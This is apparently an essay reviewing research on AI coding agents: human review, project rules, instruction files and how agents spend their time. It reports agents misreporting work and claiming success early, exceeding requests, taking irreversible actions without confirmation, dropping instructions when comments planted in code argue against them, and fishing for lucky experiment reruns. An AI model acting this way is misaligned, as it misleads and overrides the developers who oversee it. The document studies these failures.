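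The survey reviews more than 1,000 papers and did not itself test the effect of removing human feedback. The introduction to its December 2025 version does include a 19% figure, which comes from METR's trial, where experienced developers took 19% longer when they used Cursor with Claude. PYMNTS has changed the meaning of that result. METR compared people working with AI to people working without it, and the people with AI were slower, which is almost the opposite of what PYMNTS describes.

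The 53% probably comes from the same page of the survey, which says that OpenHands scored 53% on SWE-bench Verified and that a group of self-improving agents gained between 17% and 53% on that benchmark. Neither figure measures the effect of removing people. If the first is the source, PYMNTS reported the success rate of an agent working alone as the loss from removing human supervision.

PYMNTS also reports that teams with regular review points were up to 31% more accurate than those that let agents work independently. However, a literature review does not test teams itself, and PYMNTS does not name an experiment that produced the figure. Ge and colleagues rate hands-off automation "low" for code quality and close conversational collaboration "high", but these are labels in their own classification of working styles.

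The survey's section on unclear requests offers better support for the general idea. In one study it cites, models could exchange up to five messages with a user, and their pass@1 rose by about 46 percentage points on average. In another, GPT-4's score on a set of short Python problems rose from 71% to 81% when it could ask clarifying questions. Both studies used older models and small exercises, and the user answered questions rather than reviewing code. But they compare the same model with and without information from a user, which is closer to the right experiment than anything PYMNTS describes.

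### When a team does worse than its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between given options, while results looked more favourable in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people.

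These experiments predate today's coding agents, and many of them had people judge a single case with a machine's advice beside it. Programming is mostly creation, but reviewing a pull request is a choice between given options: merge or reject. A simple model shows when the same loss would appear there. Let *p* be the agent's chance of getting a change right alone. Let *c* be the share of wrong changes that a reviewer puts right, and *d* the share of right changes that the reviewer spoils, perhaps by demanding a harmful "fix". The team then succeeds with probability

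p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

and does better than the agent alone only when *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *d*). If a reviewer puts right 40% of the wrong changes and spoils 5% of the right ones, that limit is about 89%. Review would lift an agent that succeeds 60% of the time to 73%, but drag one that succeeds 95% of the time down to 92%.

On this model, the meta-analysis's findings apply to coding only where agents are already very reliable or reviewers are careless. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, which leaves plenty of room for a person to improve the result. Code reviewers can also test their suspicions more easily than a doctor who disagrees with a program about a scan. A developer who suspects that ana@ and Ana@ count as two accounts can find out by sending six requests, which should keep *d* low.

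In METR's 2025 trial, developers took longer with AI tools than they would have taken alone, and adding a human reviewer nearly always makes an agent's work more expensive. A team can therefore be the wrong choice for a prototype even when it gets more changes right than either partner would alone.

Both *c* and *d* shrink towards zero if the person goes along with the agent, and a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggests that people often do. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would argue for. The analysts, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its arguments had no effect.

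More than half of the analysts later felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The trial shows that a person in the loop may add much less independent judgement than an outsider would assume. It doesn't show that these analysts would have accepted broken code, because the options they went along with were defensible. In the three-arm experiment, such limited judgement from developers could by itself make the steering arm score about the same as the agent-only arm. Graders would see similar code from both, and the developers might sincerely report that they had made the important decisions.

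### Measuring the person or the agent

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has been measuring the wrong thing, because benchmarks reward agents for finishing ever harder tasks alone, while developers struggle more with explaining what they want, checking the results and correcting the agent's course. A benchmark score reduces a whole session to pass or fail, so two agents can have the same score even if one produces a short change that a developer understands in five minutes and the other produces a sprawling one that takes an hour.

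Wang and colleagues propose four measures to go alongside task success:

- Task alignment compares the task the user had in mind with the task the agent inferred.
- Steerability compares what the agent does after a correction with what the correction was meant to achieve.
- Verifiability is how often a person's verdict on the result agrees with the truth.
- Adaptability is how much the agent improves over repeated sessions with the same people and code.

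They think human involvement will still be needed however capable agents become, because people often work out what they want by seeing partial results. Mollick's website is an example, since he could say what was wrong with each version only once he saw it.

Wang and colleagues' diagnosis is persuasive, but their measures need improvement. For task alignment, they suggest scores such as the overlap in wording between two descriptions. "Five resets per hour per account" and "five resets per hour per address" share nearly every word, but the second would let an attacker with many addresses keep flooding the same inbox.

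Verifiability has a different weakness if researchers measure agreement as plain accuracy. When an agent is right in 95 of 100 cases, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is also right 95% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches four of the five errors but wrongly doubts six good changes scores only 93%. The share of wrong changes that reviewers catch would be more informative, as long as researchers also report false alarms.

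None of the four measures shows what the person adds to the outcome, either. An agent could be easy to steer and check, yet do just as well alone. Measuring the person's contribution requires the agent's solo score on the same tasks, which is the strongest reason to keep measuring autonomy. Solo runs are also easy to repeat for each new model and don't require recruiting developers who will follow the rules of a trial.

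Some teams, such as StrongDM, have stopped reviewing code, so an agent's solo score reflects how their software is made. METR includes tests of autonomous work among its ways of studying productivity, even after its difficulties with human trials. The solo score is also needed to calculate the cyborg gap, which, according to the LessWrong post, can show when and in which fields people stop being productive.

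## Misread requests and organisations' technical values

Hidden tests usually determine an agent's score when it works alone, but they don't check whether a change fits the organisation's technical values, such as its conventions or the packages it allows.

### A working patch that breaks three rules

Suppose the online shop's developer asks again for a limit of five password resets per hour per account. This time the agent treats ana@ and Ana@ as one account, leaves the login counter alone, and passes every hidden test. It enforces the limit by installing an outside package, which raises its own type of error on the sixth request. The agent also writes a general "limit policy" class, with settings for pages that have no limit.

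The team would have written something closer to this:

```python
if resets_in_last_hour(account) >= 5:
    raise ShopError("too_many_resets")
```

ShopError is the team's own error type, which the rest of its code is written to handle. The shop turns every ShopError into a polite message in the customer's language and records it for the support staff. The package's error bypasses this handling, so whoever makes the sixth request sees a bare English error page and the support staff get no record of it. The team also forbids new dependencies (outside packages) because each one needs security updates for as long as the shop uses it. The general class also conflicts with the team's preference for plain code.

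The agent would have had to learn each of the three rules in a different way. The ban on dependencies was in the contributor guide but not in AGENTS.md. Nobody had written down the rule about errors, but the agent could have inferred it from the code, where every error is a ShopError. Only the team knew about the preference for plain code, which dates from a discount system so elaborate that nobody dared to change it after its author left. That system is still in the repository, so the code gives mixed evidence of what the team prefers.

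Some organisations write many rules for their agents. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 rule files from different projects at a global technology company and found 15 kinds of behaviour that engineers asked for, including running the tests before finishing, keeping to the request and asking for help when unsure. One rule told the agent to follow the patterns of the surrounding code even where general style guides differed. In the shop, that rule would have covered the error class without mentioning it.

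### How often working code breaks project rules

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow the rules that projects publish for contributors. The researchers turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source Python projects into 823 automatic checks, then gave agents 500 bug-fixing tasks that each required a complete pull request. Depending on the model and harness, the agents fixed 75% to 94% of the bugs, but on average they broke 43.1% of the rules that applied.

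Those rules differ a lot in importance. One limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, which matters less than whether support staff hear about an error. Agents followed about 84% of the rules on language style, which tend to match ordinary good practice, but only 15% to 21% of those on AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of an AI tool. None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the best agents may do better.

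Truong and colleagues gave agents the address of the documentation containing the rules and told them to consult it first, but agents tried to open it in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved some of its text in 12.6%. When the researchers put the rules in a local file instead, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs. Compliance rose by only 8.75 percentage points, to about two-thirds, so most violations did not come from failing to find the rules.

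Other values become known only when a reviewer objects. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, extracted 1,787 design constraints from past code reviews and matched them to 495 issues in six projects. On the issues from SWE-bench Verified, agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but 36% to 43% of their patches broke at least one constraint. Passing the tests was only weakly associated with meeting the constraints, at no more than 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three language models judged compliance by majority vote, and human experts agreed with them about 81% of the time.

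One of these issues comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A database query returned duplicates, and an early fix removed them with a function called distinct(). The fix passed the tests, but developers later reverted it because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django users rely on. The issue then stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, it used distinct() again and passed every test in the benchmark. A test on PostgreSQL might have caught this mistake, but someone would have had to know it was needed.

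Even when the code itself contains the rule, an agent has to recognise that the rule applies to new code. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units that language models process. Its existing code repairs certain malformed characters and tries again, and a comment explains why. An agent that added a way to process text in chunks kept the repair in the old code but left it out of the new code, and still passed all 18 functional checks.

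### What developers object to

Checks like these cover only rules that researchers could identify in advance. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories to see how agents misread people in ordinary work. The sessions came from developers who had saved their conversations with agents in public repositories or agreed to public logging.

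Tang and colleagues counted a misalignment only when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model read each full session and extracted these episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass discarded any that the evidence did not support, which cut the number from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

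The researchers sorted the episodes into seven forms. One episode can have several, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| What the agent did | All episodes | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
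| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran faulty commands or tool calls | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The most common complaint was that agents ignored instructions. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. When agents misread a request, the request was usually vague and their interpretation plausible. For example, a developer who asked for pagination wanted page-by-page navigation, but the agent built an endlessly scrolling list. Agents that went beyond the request sometimes treated a question as permission to edit, or added infrastructure that nobody needed. When agents misreported their work, they mostly claimed success too early, which can cause further failures if someone builds on the claim.

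Tang and colleagues also labelled the causes, attributing 36.49% of episodes to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, 15.36% to vague or incomplete instructions, 11.11% to acting before it had learned enough about the project, and 9.47% to expanding the task. Lost context accounted for 4.30%, and the agent's default habits overrode an explicit constraint in 2.44%. In 26.85% of episodes, they could not determine the cause from the log. The largest category explains little, since "failed to follow the instruction" mostly restates the complaint. The cause labels are also less reliable than the identification of episodes, because the model that assigned the causes agreed with experts on 72 of 100 test records.

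Developers who used an agent in their editor complained more often about faulty code, while those who used one on the command line complained more about broken constraints. Damaging episodes on the command line were also more likely to affect external systems (7.82%, compared with 1.60% in editors). Command-line agents often handle deployment and version control, so they have more opportunity to do this kind of harm. But the two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not have caused these differences.

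From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and apparent completion more than obedience and honest reporting, which are harder to measure. The trend fits that explanation, but the logs contain no direct evidence about the models' training.

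### The cost of an episode and who fixed it

In 90.50% of the study's episodes, the agent wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust without damaging the system. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In these, agents took actions such as publishing a release without confirmation, or rewriting the project's history and deleting unsaved work. The exact percentages are uncertain because the model's severity labels matched the experts' on only 64 of 100 records.

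The low rate of damage also depends on people being there to object. If the shop's developer notices the new package before the merge, she loses two minutes and some trust in the agent. If she doesn't, the package goes into the live shop and may stay there for years.

Only 9.33% of episodes, or 1,504, had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of these, or about 1,376, the agent needed the developer's explicit correction to fix the problem. The developer took over in 83, and the agent corrected itself in 45. In the other episodes, the conversation ended or moved on without showing what happened.

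The study included an episode only if a developer objected, so it did not count mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained. The 91.49% therefore covers only mistakes that survived until a person saw them, and it does not show that agents almost never notice their own mistakes. The figure does suggest that an agent working alone would later fix few mistakes of this kind.

### What a study of objections cannot see

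The log shows no objection when a developer silently repairs the agent's code or accepts a bad change without noticing. Tang and colleagues point out that this affects some forms of failure more than others. People tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction, but they may fix a small bug themselves without comment.

The problem is much worse for unattended runs. The median Codex session in the study had only one user message, so at least half of those sessions had no later message in which anyone could object to the result. If the shop's developer types one sentence, merges the patch and closes the window, the log records no misalignment, even though the patch broke three of the team's rules.

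This also makes the editor and command-line rates hard to compare. Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per user message, and command-line sessions had 0.051. Command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes, or their users may have watched less closely. Measuring unattended work requires a method that doesn't depend on user complaints, such as hidden rule checks or a classifier that reads every run.

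### Correcting an agent while it runs

Meta built such a classifier into a system that also tries to correct the agent. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, described it in February 2026. They started with hundreds of runs that Meta's engineers had marked with "Dislike" and identified three classes of misbehaviour:

- Specification drift: the agent ignores instructions or makes changes that nobody requested.
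- Reasoning problems: the agent gets stuck in a loop, for instance by repeatedly reading a file that hasn't changed.
- Tool-call failures: the agent keeps calling tools with wrong arguments, or calls tools that don't exist.

Language-model classifiers then checked about 43,000 ordinary runs from five weeks of use for these problems and found at least one in 29.2%. Agents failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of runs, had tool-call failures in 14.02%, made unrequested changes in 6.62% and got stuck in loops in 5.21%. Claude Opus 4.5, the better model, failed to follow instructions in 13% of runs, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it got stuck in loops more often.

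Wink checks the record of a run every few steps while the agent works. If it detects a problem, it adds a correction, hidden from the user, to the agent's text. In one run, an engineer asked for a particular review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent started reading through the changes itself instead. Wink pointed the agent to the instruction and the right settings, and the agent then used the tool and finished the task.

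Agents reportedly recovered in 90.93% of cases when Wink intervened once in a conversation and in 79.07% when it intervened several times. Grouping the cases this way raises the first figure, because an agent that ignores one correction is likely to receive another and move into the second group. The rate for both groups combined was about 85%. A language model judged whether each agent had recovered from its next 15 steps, and some agents would have recovered without Wink.

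Comparisons with a control group show much smaller effects. Wink found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks when it only watched the agent, and in 15.14% when it also made corrections. In a 15-day experiment on live traffic, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session with Wink, and the agents used 5.3% less text. In 37% of the failed corrections that the team examined, the agent ignored the correction, which was the most common reason for failure.

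Wink can help an agent return to an instruction it has received. In the shop, it could flag an unrequested change, but it would have no basis for flagging the wrong error class unless someone had written that rule into the agent's instructions.

### Instructions that conflict with a model's priorities

An agent may also follow an instruction at first and abandon it later because the model favours a competing value. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They gave agents 12 programming requests in sequence and put an instruction in AGENTS.md that favoured one value over another. The three pairs of values were usefulness of data against privacy, convenience against security, and speed against security. In the convenience condition, for example, the instruction was to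 write test passwords directly into the code.

In some runs, the researchers also planted arguments against the instruction in code comments. These ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem. They ran each condition ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and a program checked after each request whether the agent had complied.

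GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 were far more likely to drift towards security and privacy than away from them. When comments urged security, GPT-5 mini had broken the instruction to favour speed by the ninth request in every run. Haiku 4.5 rarely broke an instruction without such comments but often did with them. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes stopped anonymising customer records when comments complained about lost accuracy.

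Some of this drift looks like good judgement. An engineer who read that auditors objected to raw personal data would hesitate too, and would probably ask whoever wrote the instruction. But anyone who can edit the code can add a comment, so an attacker could override a team's decision with a false warning. Because the drift is gradual, a developer who checked only the first task or two might also find full compliance and leave the agent unsupervised for the other ten.

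The experiment used small codebases, three fairly small models and only safety-related values, so it doesn't show that an agent told to write plain code would drift towards elaborate code. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, default habits overrode an explicit constraint in few episodes, which suggests that such direct conflicts are a minor cause of developers' complaints.

### Instruction files

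Putting a rule in AGENTS.md at least ensures that the agent receives it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents without a reminder opened a project's separate policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs. Similarly, the agent never opened the guide that contained the shop's ban on dependencies.

Agents often act on what these files contain. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that agents used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. But the files hardly affected whether agents solved the task. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be chance, and files generated by a language model lowered it slightly. The generated files also raised computing costs by 20% to 23%, because agents searched and tested more.

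In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness across 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. The near-misses that Khatri examined came from engineering mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented. But the experiment had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it could easily have missed a useful improvement.

Both studies scored functional tests, so they are poor evidence about technical values. The 8.75-point increase in rule-following that Truong and colleagues measured is more relevant, as is an experiment by He and colleagues. They built a tool that collects a project's rules from its documentation and code and writes them up for the agent. Agents given these rules complied with 7% to 11% more of the project's norms in relative terms, and with 32% to 45% more of its contribution requirements, such as updating the changelog. About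 one in seven rules in a checked sample was wrong, so a person should read the list before agents rely on it.

Shortening or rearranging the configuration file may not do much to make an agent follow it. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions in which Claude Code was told to begin every new or modified function with the same short comment. Neither the length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the position of the instruction detectably affected compliance. However, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function that the agent wrote. McMillan had not set out to test for this pattern, and the decline was uneven. If the pattern holds more generally, it is a particular concern for long unattended runs.

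Outdated instruction files can lead coding agents to break working code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instruction file contradicted all the existing code, for example by prescribing a different way to log messages. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

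Xu and Wu attribute this to models learning to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that text hidden in a web page can't redirect them. The harness presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. When a sentence added to the user's own instruction file told agents to follow the code if it disagreed with the documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

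That sentence helps only when the file is outdated rather than the code, as was always the case in the experiment. If the shop decided to replace ShopError with a new class and updated AGENTS.md first, most of the code would still use the old class, so an agent with this extra sentence would keep using it too.

When a program can check a rule, a check is safer than an instruction. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 88.3% compliance with ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. The shop could reject any change that adds a package and search new code for errors other than ShopError. A preference for plain code is much harder to turn into a check.

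### Written specifications

In specification-driven development, people do more work before the agent starts. The team writes a specification, stores it with the code and tracks its changes, and agents produce the code, tests and documentation from it. Díaz and colleagues argue that reviewers can then judge a change against the agreed specification, and that newcomers can find out why the code exists after the original chat has disappeared. They rely mainly on practitioners' reports and proposals, and know of no peer-reviewed study that has measured the effects.

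Some indirect evidence suggests that complete instructions help. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) compares agents that receive a full task at the start with agents that learn the requirements gradually from a simulated user. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks in the gradual version, although they worked longer and recovered most of what the user wanted. Both versions used the same final tests and differed only in how the agents received the information, which was more like a real conversation in the gradual version.

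Agents can still ignore a complete specification. Yu and colleagues gave agents the design constraints for each issue and told them to revise their patches. The share of patches that broke a constraint fell by at most 6.35 percentage points and stayed above 30%. Tang and colleagues attributed 15.36% of episodes to vague instructions and more than twice as many to agents not following clear ones. The share due to vagueness may be too low, because a developer who realises that a request was unclear may add the missing detail without objecting.

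The shop's developer could cover all three rules by writing "use ShopError, add no packages, and don't build anything for other pages", but she has to think of them first. People easily forget to mention habits they take for granted. A specification also goes out of date unless someone maintains it, and there is no reason to expect agents to be more sceptical of an old specification than of an old instruction file.

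### Questions to the user

If the team's preference for plain code isn't written down, the agent could ask about it. In the older experiments that Ge and colleagues surveyed, models did much better when they could exchange a few messages with a user. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that when agents questioned a simulated user before starting incompletely specified software tasks, results often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions rose, because the extra answers included irrelevant or unusable information.

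A good question is easy for the user to answer and concerns a decision that matters. The shop's developer could answer "Should I add a rate-limiting package or write the counter myself?" in a few seconds, and the answer would reveal the ban on dependencies. If asked "Do you have any coding preferences?", the developer probably wouldn't mention the discount system. The agent also has to recognise that there is a decision to make, and it may treat installing a popular package as routine.

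An agent that asks questions may still get the task wrong because it asked the wrong things or misused the answers. To distinguish these problems, the *SWE-Clar* benchmark (2026) has the agent question a simulated client, then scores the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the software it builds.

Questions also take up people's time. In Tang and colleagues' logs, some agents broke developers' constraints by repeatedly asking for confirmation after being told not to. In an unattended run, a question may end the work. When McMillan ran agents with no one to reply, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes returned a clarifying question and no code. An agent could instead make a cautious choice and list its assumptions in the pull request. That would protect the organisation only if someone read the list before the merge, and the work would then be supervised.

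## Poor allocation of effort

An agent can understand a request, follow all the team's rules and still spend its time on the wrong things. Tests rarely reveal this, because a correct fix passes whether the problem was trivial or serious.

### Ten hours on 2% of the running time

Suppose the online shop's nightly stock report takes 100 minutes to produce. A database query takes 70 of those minutes, formatting the prices takes two, and everything else takes 28. The developer gives an agent ten hours to speed up the report. The agent finds some clumsy code in the price formatter and spends all ten hours on it.

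Amdahl's law, a standard formula in performance engineering, gives the most that this could achieve. If one part of a program takes a share *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the new running time as a share of the old is

T = (1 − f) + f/s

The formatter takes 2% of the report's running time (*f* = 0.02), so making it ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 minutes to 98.2. Even if formatting took no time, the report would take 98 minutes. Doubling the speed of the query would cut the total to 65 minutes.

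This agent put too much effort into an unimportant part of the right task. It could also have chosen the wrong task, such as speeding up a report that nobody reads any more. Or it could have found the slow query, cut its running time by 10% in forty minutes and stopped, with the important part unfinished and more than nine hours left. Working longer would help only in the last case.

A profiler, which measures how long each part of a program takes, would have pointed the agent to the query. According to *PerfAgent* (2026), agents that optimise whole repositories don't make full use of profilers, so they often miss bottlenecks. They also tend to stop after the first change that passes the tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) summarises earlier results that fit this account. On 498 optimisation tasks in 2025, agents achieved less than 23% of the experts' speed-up. On 81 performance bugs in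 .NET software, one agent's success rate rose from 3% to 20% when it had to time the program before and after its fix.

Newer agents still vary a lot in how well they do this work. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested 16 agents on 32 tasks, many of them scientific applications, and the size of the speed-up separated them.

### Performance pull requests by agents and people

In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people, all aimed at improving performance. The pull requests came from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars between December 2024 and June 2026. The researchers matched the two groups week by week and used language models to classify the evidence each pull request gave for its claims.

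| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Reported some validation | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Relied mainly on a benchmark, among those with validation | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Reported validation for tidying changes | 83.0% | 73.5% |
| Reported validation for changes aimed at resource use | 81.7% | 82.8% |

Agents and people used similar kinds of optimisation, but agents more often argued from the code that a change should help and less often measured whether it did.

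The last two rows of the table show most directly how people and agents set priorities. People offered evidence less often for tidying changes, such as removing dead code or repeated work, than for changes aimed at resource use, such as caching results for reuse, while agents offered it about equally often for both. People may have been saving their effort for the doubtful cases, since a reader can usually predict the effect of tidying, but a cache may help under one workload and waste memory under another.

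This looks more like a uniform habit than neglect of what matters, since agents supported their resource changes with evidence about as often as people did. An unnecessary benchmark may also take an agent very little effort. The pattern would be an allocation problem if gathering evidence for tidying took time that the harder changes needed, but the study has no data on time spent.

Peng and colleagues relied on what the pull requests reported and did not rerun the benchmarks. They warn that agents may have learned to imitate the form of a validation report without getting better at measuring performance. About half of the validated pull requests in both groups gave no performance figure.

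The merge rates are even weaker evidence about priorities, because the two groups were not matched by project or programming language, and a maintainer may reject a sound optimisation for many reasons. The size of the gap also depends on the sample. The pilot study, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), found merge rates of 57% for agents and 65% for people, but it included only 83 human pull requests. Agents do seem to have more trouble getting performance work accepted than other work. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) reports that projects rejected 36.5% of agents' performance pull requests and 22.7% of their other pull requests.

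The gap in benchmark use between agents and people had closed by June 2026. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of agents' validated pull requests and 49.4% of people's. A year later, the shares were 60.1% for agents and 58.7% for people. The human share had no clear trend over the whole period, so the gap closed because agents used benchmarks more. Their overall share of 46.1% therefore understates how often recent agents rely on benchmarks.

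### What agents do with long budgets

The agents of 2024 made poor use of long time limits. In METR's RE-Bench study, the best agents scored four times as high as machine-learning experts at two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours, and with still more time they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents couldn't keep up with the experts' continued improvement even though METR counted each agent's best result from several fresh attempts.

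In 2026, many agents stop long before their time is up. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs on two benchmarks that grade work as the agent submits it and keep the best result. On AutoLab, which has 36 research-engineering tasks with limits of two to 12 hours, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, after a median of 32% of the allotted time. On FrontierSWE, which has 34 software tasks and a 20-hour limit, 77% of runs ended early, after a median of 53% of the time.

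Many agents stop when they could still improve their score. Zheng and colleagues compared runs that stopped early with runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that point but kept going. The runs that continued gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE by the deadline.

Agents tended to stop just after submitting something, but that last submission was a new best only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE. When agents stopped by themselves on AutoLab, they claimed in 87% of their final messages that the work was complete. Agents checked the clock in only 10% of runs.

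GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped at a median of 21% of the AutoLab budget, while some other models typically used all of it. The two models that stopped earliest gained the least per hour allowed but the most per hour worked. Similarly, Bespoke Labs found that the ranking of models on 29 machine-learning research tasks depended on how much of a 24-hour period it counted.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that agents also stop early on ordinary software work in which each step builds on their previous code. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of its time budget, leaving well over an hour unused. These agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. On one task, a successful run compared the output for two versions of a file format. That comparison exposes an error that a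 failing Claude Fable 5.1 run left in place. The failing agent had time left to make the same comparison, but we can't tell whether it would have done so if it had kept working.

More computing power helps when agents use it, but getting them to use it productively is difficult. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that newer models benefit the most from a larger computing budget, and that fixed limits cut off the longest tasks first.

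### Small fixes and failed repairs

On short bug fixes, agents often make the opposite mistake and continue after the problem is solved. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of each run and later tested each version with the benchmark's hidden tests. In successful runs by their two main models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct version. GPT-6 Luna reached a correct fix at a median of nine steps, then typically continued for six more.

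Agents spent 48% to 63% of these extra steps on verification, such as running tests, and most of the rest on exploring the code. Some of this is necessary to check whether the fix is correct. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version.

These results are compatible with agents stopping early on long tasks. SWE-bench fixes are small, so a few rounds of checking take up a large share of the run. A ten-hour optimisation task has no obvious end, so an agent that stops after the same amount of checking has used little of its time. In both cases, the agent is poor at judging whether more work would help.

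Failed runs can waste even more effort. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that most failed runs of command-line agents continued long after they could no longer succeed. In 24% of them, the agent kept repairing the wrong problem, and those repairs accounted for 39% of all the wasted execution. An agent that mistakenly attributes the slow stock report to price formatting could spend hours making competent edits that barely speed it up.

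*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a study in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, since they take longer and fail more often. *Multi-step SWE* compared passing and failing runs of the same model on the same step and found that they lasted about equally long.

Failed runs raise the price of the successes. If a share *p* of runs succeed, a successful run costs *a* on average and a failed one costs *b*, then

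cost per solved task = [p × a + (1 − p) × b] / p

For example, suppose half the runs succeed and a failed run costs 1.5 times as much as a successful one. Each solved task then costs 2.5 times as much as a successful run. If someone could recognise the failing runs and stop them halfway, each solved task would cost only 1.75 times as much.

### Choosing what to work on

Most benchmarks have fixed tasks, so they don't measure whether an agent chooses the right task to work on. Open-source projects provide some evidence. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,000 pull requests by agents and found that duplicate submissions were one of the common reasons for failure. The effort spent on a duplicate is wasted even if its code is good.

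Poor allocation of effort is clearer in research projects, where agents have more freedom to choose. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two agents had six days and thousands of dollars to work on open research questions from human-written papers. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed expert reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data. Both runs ended with hours left and less than half of the budget for paid model calls spent, although the instructions encouraged the agents to use the money. The original papers' authors rejected both results.

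Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents used a lot of computing time poorly. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better training method. After adjusting for slower training, the better agent achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a human-written paper. When progress stalled, both agents reran nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, started on the right method but abandoned it after several negative results.

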